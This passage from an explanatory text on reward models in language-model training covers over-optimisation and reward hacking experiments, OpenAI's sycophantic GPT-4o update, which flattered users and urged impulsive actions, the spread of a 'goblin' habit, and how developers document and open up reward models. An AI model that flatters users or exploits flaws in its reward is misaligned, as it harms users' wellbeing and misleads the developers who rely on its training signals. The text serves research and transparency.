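Reward models that reason before judging don't reliably avoid over-optimisation either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes experiments in which these models beat answer-only models on validation tests, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy was trained against them. This fits the earlier finding that, among decent reward models, accuracy is a poor guide to which one will train the best policy.

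### When the better answers carry the bias

The painkiller example assumed that the brand was unrelated to quality. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied what happens when a feature like this is correlated with quality. They trained a language model whose good answers tended to repeat the word "AI", relevant or not, and whose answers without the word tended to be unhelpful or harmful. They then tested four outside reward models that had not been trained on this model's answers.

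Four reward models scored 1,000 pairs of answers with similar content, one with the keyword and one without. All four usually gave the answer without it the higher score. But when the same reward models scored the language model's own answers during best-of-n, those with the keyword scored higher on average.

| Reward model | Matched pairs in which the keyword version won | Average effect of the keyword in matched pairs | Average lead of keyword answers in best-of-n |
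|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 24.2% | −4.52 | +31.1 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | 12.9% | −1.57 | +6.54 |
| QRM | 30.3% | −0.36 | +1.02 |

The reward models use different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. For the Skywork model, the keyword lowers an answer's score by 4.5 points, but the better writing that comes with it raises the score by far more. The averages in the last column pool different prompts, so the exact leads are unreliable. With all four reward models, the keyword became more common among the selected answers as n increased. This is stronger evidence because best-of-n compares answers only within a prompt.

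A further experiment shows that the keyword became more frequent because the answers containing it were better. When Hahm and colleagues made answers with and without the keyword equally good and trained a reward model on them, selection did not increase the keyword's frequency. When the keyword answers were only slightly better, their share rose from 11% to 33% at n = 16.

Training a new reward model on the original language model's answers worsened the problem. GPT-4.1, which ranked the answers for the training data, preferred the version without the keyword in 79% of matched pairs, but the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the version with the keyword in 77%. GPT-4.1 had chosen the better answers despite the keyword, but the preference pairs recorded only which answer it chose. After PPO training with this reward model, nearly every answer contained the keyword. Best-of-n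 selection also amplified brand promotion and political propaganda in tests with other language models built in the same way.

The researchers deliberately linked the keyword to answer quality, and the poor answers were much worse than a normal chatbot's. They leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. Milder links seem plausible, since a model may learn its best answers and its odd habits from the same texts.

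Counterfactual pairs can show whether a feature raises an answer's reward score, but not whether the feature will spread, because selection acts on whole answers. An audit should also sample many answers from the policy that developers intend to train, select those the reward model scores highest, and compare how often the feature appears before and after selection. If the feature lowers scores in pairs but becomes more common after selection, the cause lies in the answers the policy produces, and correcting how the reward model scores the feature won't solve the problem. The policy first needs to produce good answers without the feature so that they can be selected.

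Three published designs for more robust reward models did not solve the problem either. With one, nearly all of the PPO-trained policy's answers eventually contained the keyword. The other two slowed its spread, but the policies trained with them also improved much less.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

The best-known case from a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

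OpenAI reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the existing reward signals. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Automated tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions.

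OpenAI's explanation of the cause is an inference. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings likely amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and it published no training runs that left out one change at a time, so the published evidence can't separate the effect of the thumbs-based reward from that of the other changes. The thumbs-based reward is still a plausible cause, especially as Sodhi and colleagues later found that a reward model trained on ordinary users' choices favoured agreeable, confident answers.

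The company also did not measure how many people the update harmed. It described risks involving mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The case is strong evidence that a widely used model behaved in a potentially harmful way, but weaker evidence about which reward caused the behaviour. The users who tried the model seemed to like it, which illustrates Casper and colleagues' warning about using approval as the final test.

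### A reward for goblins

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The company traced the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That works out to roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

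The company then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked. During training, mentions of creatures increased by nearly the same proportion with and without a prompt asking for the Nerdy personality, although the company applied this reward only with that prompt.

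OpenAI inferred from these measurements that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. It also described a likely feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's answers as training examples, making the model even more likely to use the word. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, but the company did not report how much these contributed to the habit.

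The comparison of answers doesn't show that the word "goblin" itself raised the score. Answers with goblins may have been more playful, which the reward was meant to encourage. As with the keyword in Hahm and colleagues' experiments, the word could have spread even if it had no effect on the score. Swapping the creature for a plainer image and scoring both versions would help tell these explanations apart.

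OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and later reported removing the reward and filtering creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction telling its coding tool, Codex, not to mention goblins.

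## What developers publish and what a report should contain

How much outsiders can learn about a reward model depends largely on what its developer publishes. For example, ChatGPT's users could see the goblins in its responses, but only OpenAI could compare the rewards that encouraged them.

### Datasheets, model cards and Reward Reports

Datasheets and model cards are the usual forms of documentation in machine learning. A datasheet describes a dataset, including who collected it and why. A model card describes a trained model, including its intended uses and test results. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed adding a document about the goal that training optimises, since neither datasheets nor model cards focus on it. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a template with six sections.

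| Section | What developers write down |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when the reward was in use, whom to contact |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, the measures watched but left out, known ways of gaming the reward |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected, who has a say, how users can contest a decision |
| Implementation | How the reward was built and measured, the algorithm, where data comes from, how often retraining happens |
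| Evaluation | Test results, and how well they predict behaviour in use |
| System maintenance | When to revise the report, which events force a revision, a changelog |

The main difference from a model card is the changelog, where developers record what they changed, why, and whether the system then behaved as they expected. Gilbert and colleagues argue that a new model card for each version wouldn't replace the changelog, because cards don't record why developers chose a method or what evidence would change their minds. A chatbot's effects can also change while the model stays the same, for instance when people start using it instead of a search engine. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) applies the same reasoning to systems that don't formally use reinforcement learning but still adapt to data from their surroundings.

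Such a document might have helped with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, because anyone filling in the template's field for measures "watched but left out" would at least have had to decide whether to list flattery there.

Some governments were already asking for documentation when the template appeared. Gilbert and colleagues mention the European Commission's draft AI Act and an assessment that Canada requires when its government buys automated systems. They object that such rules often assume that a system stays the same after release.

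### A Reward Report for a chatbot

Gilbert and colleagues filled in the template for BlenderBot 3 with help from the chatbot's designers at Meta. Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 and intended to improve it through users' feedback. Users could give each message a thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs down, they chose a reason, such as "Off Topic or Ignoring Me".

The evaluation section is the most useful part. Users gave a thumbs up to only 4% of the largest version's messages, and flagged about 1% as off-topic and another 1% as nonsensical or incorrect. Gilbert and colleagues suspect that people rated only exceptionally good or bad messages, so the ratings may make the chatbot look better than it was. Paid workers who rated a sample of these messages agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. Workers who disliked a message from the smallest version were more likely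 than users to say it ignored the user, and less likely to call it rude. A reward model trained on the workers' ratings would therefore penalise somewhat different faults from one trained on the users' ratings.

The report gives much less detail about the reward itself. The implementation section describes the reward as minimising safety risk, although an earlier section also lists users' votes among the performance measures. The field for how the reward's components are measured is empty. Meta had not published how often it would retrain the chatbot or how it would weigh users' ratings against paid labels. As of January 2023, the designers had not specified what would trigger an update, and the changelog recorded no changes.

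These gaps show that Meta had published far more about its tests than about what it would optimise. But a report full of gaps can't show whether the format works over time. Gilbert and colleagues instead illustrate the changelog with an imagined deployment of a traffic controller. When the controller earned less reward on a real motorway than in simulation, the team reviewed the simulation, found that the simulated stretch of road was too short for traffic jams to form, and lengthened it from 500 to 800 metres. The changelog entry records what the team predicted, how the prediction failed and what they changed in response, which a table of test scores would not.

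### A checklist for reward models

Lambert and colleagues recommended Reward Reports for RLHF in 2023, but the template covers a whole system and leaves little space for a learned reward model. Their questions about base models, data and optimisation are more specific. Casper and colleagues published a list of recommended disclosures the same year. The table combines these questions and disclosures and adds tests from later research.

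| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Which preferences the model should and should not encode, and its intended uses |
| Base model | Name and version, what is known of its training text, results with another base model |
| Prompts and answers | Where they came from, how developers selected them, safeguards against planted data |
| Labellers | How many, how the developer chose and trained them, their backgrounds, whether they were paid |
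| Feedback | Choices, ratings or user behaviour, the written instructions, how often labellers agreed |
| Weighting | The loss, the treatment of disagreement, whether some subjects count for more |
| Tests | Accuracy by subject and group, biases with effect sizes, safety tests, the reference for each |
| Optimisation | How developers trained policies with the model, training curves, the policies' test results |
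| Upkeep | Date, expected risks, audits, plans for monitoring, a changelog |

Naming the base model and the training data lets readers see which reward models may share a preference. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models on the first RewardBench used, directly or indirectly, the same base model or very similar training data. If several of these models favour the same answer, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is good than agreement among independently built models would be.

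The labellers' working conditions matter because people hired to apply instructions may choose differently from volunteers. Lambert and colleagues ask whether paid labellers follow their instructions or their own values, and whether hours of repetitive labelling change their preferences. A developer could check whether preferences shift by giving labellers some of the same pairs at the start and end of a shift. The kind of feedback also matters, because a reward learned from users' behaviour reflects what keeps them using a product, which may differ from what they would choose on reflection. In Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, Lambert predicted in 2023 that companies would also learn from behaviour such as closing a tab while the chatbot is writing or asking it to try again.

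Weighting is easy to overlook because the standard loss seems neutral. Unless the developer decides otherwise, it gives a choice between two answers about chest pain the same weight as a choice between two recipes. Lambert and colleagues ask whether such choices should count equally.

For optimisation, they recommend publishing training curves, which are standard in other reinforcement learning work but often missing from RLHF papers. Plotting the reward alongside human ratings would reveal over-optimisation.

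### What public cards answer

The next table compares three public cards for open reward models: Skywork's card for Skywork-Reward-V2, Ai2's *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2* (Ai2 is the Allen Institute for AI, which also built RewardBench 2), and the card for NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-70b-reward*, last updated in November 2024.

| Item | Skywork | Ai2 | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Named | Named | Named |
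| Preference data | 26 million pairs, selected by people and AI | Two named public datasets | One named public dataset, labelled by people |
| Labellers' backgrounds | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Accuracy | Overall scores on seven benchmarks | Six subject scores for each of 18 versions | Blank |
| Separate safety score | Blank | Given for each version | Blank |
| Measures against bias | Blank | Blank | "None" |
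| Groups tested | Blank | Blank | "Not Applicable" |
| Results of trained policies | Blank | Blank | Blank |

NVIDIA's "None" is more useful than a blank, because a reader knows that the company considered the question and took no measures. "Not Applicable" is harder to defend, because tests on other reward models have found differences by dialect, gender and race, so the question does apply to models that output only a score. The performance field lists "Throughput and Latency", which describe how fast the model runs rather than how well it judges answers.

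NVIDIA also warns that the model may produce toxic text, although the same card lists the model's output as a single number. Similarly, the bias and risks section of Ai2's card for *OLMo 2 1124 7B RM* warns that OLMo 2 models can produce problematic outputs, and the card's performance table compares chat models on tasks such as school mathematics. The card for *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B RM* does the same. These warnings make sense for chatbots, but the main risk of a reward model is that another model trained with it will learn an unwanted preference.

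The RewardBench 2 card from Ai2 is much more informative, because outsiders can use its results to study the effect of the training data. The table shows versions with the same base model, learning rate and number of passes through the data. The ranges cover three versions for which the card lists identical settings.

| Training data | Overall | Factuality | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
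| Tulu (three versions) | 65.7 to 69.4 | 72.4 to 75.4 | 82.9 to 86.7 | 70.3 to 76.2 |
| Skywork (one version) | 70.5 | 62.5 | 92.0 | 92.3 |

The overall scores are close, and the three Tulu versions differ by up to 3.7 points, so an overall lead of one or two points means little. The subject scores differ far more. Choosing the Skywork data improves safety and focus but makes the reward model worse at recognising false claims. A developer who published only the best version would hide both this trade-off and the variation between runs. Ai2 recommends the version with the highest score of the 18, 72.8. That score is probably slightly too high, because the top score among 18 versions is likely to be partly due to chance.

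The developers' papers include some of the information missing from the cards. Malik and colleagues report how policies performed after training with Ai2's reward models, and Liu and colleagues explain how Skywork selected its 26 million pairs. The Skywork team started with public preference data from more than 40 sources. In the first stage, people checked some pairs, and language models labelled others after seeing similar pairs that people had checked. The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs without human labelling.

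Skywork's labellers judged each pair of answers using a guideline, rather than simply choosing the answer they liked. A language model drafted the guidelines, people could correct them, and the labellers could consult search engines and AI assistants. In a comparison on one round of data, labels made under this full procedure raised the average benchmark score by 3.2 points, while labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised it by 0.4. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may not fully capture minority preferences. Because the labels were based on guidelines, the reward model learned to apply guidelines, which is a sensible aim for questions of fact but more debatable for questions of taste.

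The second stage also let an earlier reward model influence the data for the next one. In one of the two filters, pairs stayed in the data without further checks if the earlier model agreed with their labels, and a language model judged the rest again. If the earlier model penalised hedging, it would pass pairs labelled in favour of a confident answer and send those favouring a hedged one for the extra check. Nobody has shown that this caused the hedging penalty in Skywork's models, but a good report would mention the possibility. Skywork also had a language model mark how controversial pairs were, so it could publish accuracy on controversial questions without collecting new labels.

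Larger companies' reward models are mostly private, but an OpenAI post by Sodhi and colleagues includes rubrics that describe in words what two of the company's reward models seem to favour, including unflattering details. The open cards lack such descriptions, but they document the models' origins better than the post does. Sodhi and colleagues don't give either reward model's name, base model or number of preference pairs, and they don't specify whether either model was used to train a released product.

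### A filled-in example

The following report covers Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as of December 2026. "Blank" means that Skywork's model card has no entry for that item. The outside results on length, hedging and option order come from Fein and colleagues, and those on invented details and triple spaces come from Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy.

| Item | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2025 | Paper |
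| Intended use | "Most use cases", with up to 16,384 tokens and no system prompt | Card |
| Uses to avoid | Blank | |
| Base model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Card |
| Data | 26 million pairs from public sources | Card, paper |
| Labelling | A guideline for each pair, with AI labels for most of the data | Paper |
| Labellers' number and backgrounds | Blank | |
| Loss | Bradley–Terry | Card |
| Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | 84.1% | Card |
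| Accuracy, Chatbot Arena votes | 77.3% | Card |
| Formatting | 95.0% accuracy with equal formatting, 86.5% when the wrong answer looks better | Paper |
| Length | A correct maths solution beats a wrong one in 75.2% of cases if concise, 67.7% if padded | Outside test |
| Hedging | A hedged correct maths answer beats an unhedged wrong one in 26.5% of cases | Outside test |
| Option order | Changes accuracy by 24 points on maths, 0 on mixed reasoning tasks | Outside test |
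| Invented details | Raise the score by 2.52 on average | Outside test |
| Triple spaces | Change the score by −3.68 to +2.37, depending on the topic | Outside test |
| Tests by group, dialect or political view | Blank | |
| Safety | 96.7% on RewardBench 2 Safety, 82.8% on harmlessness in the benchmark RMB | Paper |
| Search for harmful text with high scores | Blank | |
| Policies trained with it | Training runs and human ratings, in an appendix | Paper |
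| Harm to users | Blank | |
| Plan for revisions, changelog | Blank | |

The reference differs from row to row. For length, hedging and option order, it is the known correct answer. For invented details and triple spaces, it is Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdict. The benchmark RMB uses GPT-4's ratings, which people then checked. A single entry called "bias" would hide these differences.

Outsiders found most of the biases in the table, which was possible because Skywork released the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Skywork itself measured the model's sensitivity to formatting and presents the result as a strength, with some justification. On the same test, an earlier 70-billion-parameter model's score fell from 80.0% to 54.0% when the wrong answer looked better.

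The points in the table can't be read as choice probabilities. In the card's example, a correct solution to a problem about sharing apples scores 23.0 and an incorrect one 3.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap of 19.4 would mean that people choose the wrong solution about four times in a billion, but real labellers make mistakes far more often. A report should therefore state how widely scores usually vary between answers to the same prompt, so that readers can judge whether 2.52 points is a lot. It should also name the software, because scores can differ between programs. When Skywork ran the same example in another program, the correct solution scored 23.125.

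The Arena result of 77.3% also needs an explanation, because none of the judges that Lai and colleagues tested agreed with such votes more than 70% of the time. Skywork's data may be better, or its public sources may include some of the same votes or very similar ones. Data for an earlier Skywork model had a similar overlap, and Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from it because they closely resembled prompts in RewardBench. The cleaned dataset became the starting point for V2, but the V2 card gives no count of removed pairs for the rest of V2's data.

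Scores need dates and versions even when the model hasn't changed. For that earlier model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the V2 card lists a score of 72.1 on RM-Bench, while Liu and colleagues report 64.7. A reader comparing the old and new models would see a gain of about 21 points in the first source and 28 in the second.

The entry on groups should stay blank until someone runs StereoSet on V2. Ghazaryan and Dönmez published StereoSet results for the earlier model, which has the same base model, but V2 learned from over 300 times as many pairs, so its preferences could easily differ. The test would take little compute, because StereoSet's 2,123 comparisons require scores for only about 4,200 short texts.

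One entry on the card is a good example for others. Skywork also released a version trained on 40 million pairs, which scores higher on all seven benchmarks, but recommends it only for research because of uncertainty about the data. Skywork had reversed the labels on about a third of the pairs, and Liu and colleagues explain that they lacked the resources to check them further.

### Access to the scores

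A written report depends on which tests the developer chooses, while outsiders with access to the reward model's scores can run their own tests. In 2023, Interconnects called on OpenAI and Anthropic to offer researchers this access, because reward models shape what millions of people read and companies were asking the public to trust them. Lambert and colleagues added that outsiders can look for faults in a private chatbot by talking to it, but can't do the same with a private reward model. The developer may then reuse that reward model to train the next chatbot.

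The evidence since then supports their case. Outside researchers used open reward models to find the penalty for hedging, the preference for triple spaces and the differences between base models. Private models may have similar faults that only their developers can find. OpenAI did find some in its own models, but the goblin habit had reached users before OpenAI found it.

The commercial objection is also reasonable. A competitor could use the scores to train its own chatbot or copy the reward model. Gao and colleagues showed that copying is practical by training their proxies entirely on labels from a larger reward model. Lambert argued that reward models reveal less valuable property than chatbots do, because competitors already train on chatbots' answers. That was a guess about companies' interests, and a company that had spent heavily on preference data might disagree.

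Open scores could also help people exploit a reward model. Someone could search for nonsense that scores highly, as Christian and colleagues did. Finding it wouldn't give an ordinary user control over a chatbot, because developers usually use the reward model only before release. The danger is greater if the developer uses the model to choose answers for users or to select web text for training, since an attacker could then write text that scores highly. But a weakness that outsiders can find may also show up during the developer's own training, so finding it early helps the developer too.

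Access doesn't have to be all or nothing.

| Access | Tests outsiders can run | Main risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer scores outsiders' pairs and returns averages | Paired answers, group tests | Very little leaks |
| Limited number of individual scores | The same tests, plus small searches | Users may pool their allowances |
| Unlimited scores | Large searches, every one-word answer | Copying, training on the scores |
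| Model weights | All of these, plus study and editing of internals | No control after release |

A small allowance would probably be worth offering. Bharadwaj and colleagues needed 500 pairs to test five features, while Gao and colleagues' proxies learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. An allowance of 1,000 pairs would therefore permit a serious audit but give little help to someone trying to copy the model. Copying may take fewer comparisons with today's base models, and exact scores reveal more than choices do, so developers should test the 2,000-comparison threshold before relying on it. Scoring every one-word answer would still need a far larger allowance.

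Hosted scoring is technically routine. NVIDIA, for example, offers its reward model through an API that takes a conversation and returns a score. For private models, Casper and colleagues suggest that companies disclose sensitive details to auditors instead of the public. This protects trade secrets, but readers have to trust the auditor, so the auditor should at least publish which tests it ran and what it found.

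### Reports without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation leaves no reward network to describe, but most of the checklist still applies. The developer can report the preference pairs, the labellers, the starting model and the penalty weight β, and can also use the implicit reward to test accuracy and bias. *RewardBench* ranked models trained this way on the same leaderboard as ordinary reward models.

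Calculating an answer's implicit reward requires its probability under both the starting model and the trained one. Suppose training raises the log-probability of answer A from −46 to −40 and lowers that of answer B from −49 to −50. With β = 0.1, A's implicit reward is 0.6 and B's is −0.1. The gap of 0.7 corresponds to people choosing A 67% of the time. If the developer releases only the trained model, outsiders know the −40 and the −50 but can't tell how much of the difference came from the preference data. A report on such a model should include the starting model, or at least its probabilities for a standard set of answers.

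For an LLM judge, the report should contain the judge's name and exact version, the full prompt, the rubric, and the rule for turning verdicts into a reward. Outsiders can dispute a rubric more easily than network weights. A rubric that Sodhi and colleagues extracted partway through training gave 30% of the score to fulfilling the task, 20% to accuracy and 5% to safety, with different percentages for sensitive topics. If a company trained a chatbot with such a rubric, a doctor could object that 20% is too little for accuracy in medical answers.

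Publishing the rubric is not enough, however, because the judge may apply it badly. For example, a judge told to ignore length may still favour long answers. *Beyond Rubrics* sorted the failures of rubric-guided judging by cause and included a category for those that didn't come from the rubric. The report therefore needs the same tests of paired answers as for a scalar model, run with the actual judge and prompt. If the judge is another company's product, that company may update it without notice, so the developer should repeat a fixed set of tests regularly and record any change in the changelog.

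Many chatbots learn from several rewards at once, such as a reward model, a judge and users' ratings. Gilbert and colleagues' template has a field for how developers scale and combine the parts of a reward. Separate cards for each reward would not have shown the change in balance between rewards that OpenAI blames for GPT-4o's sycophantic update.
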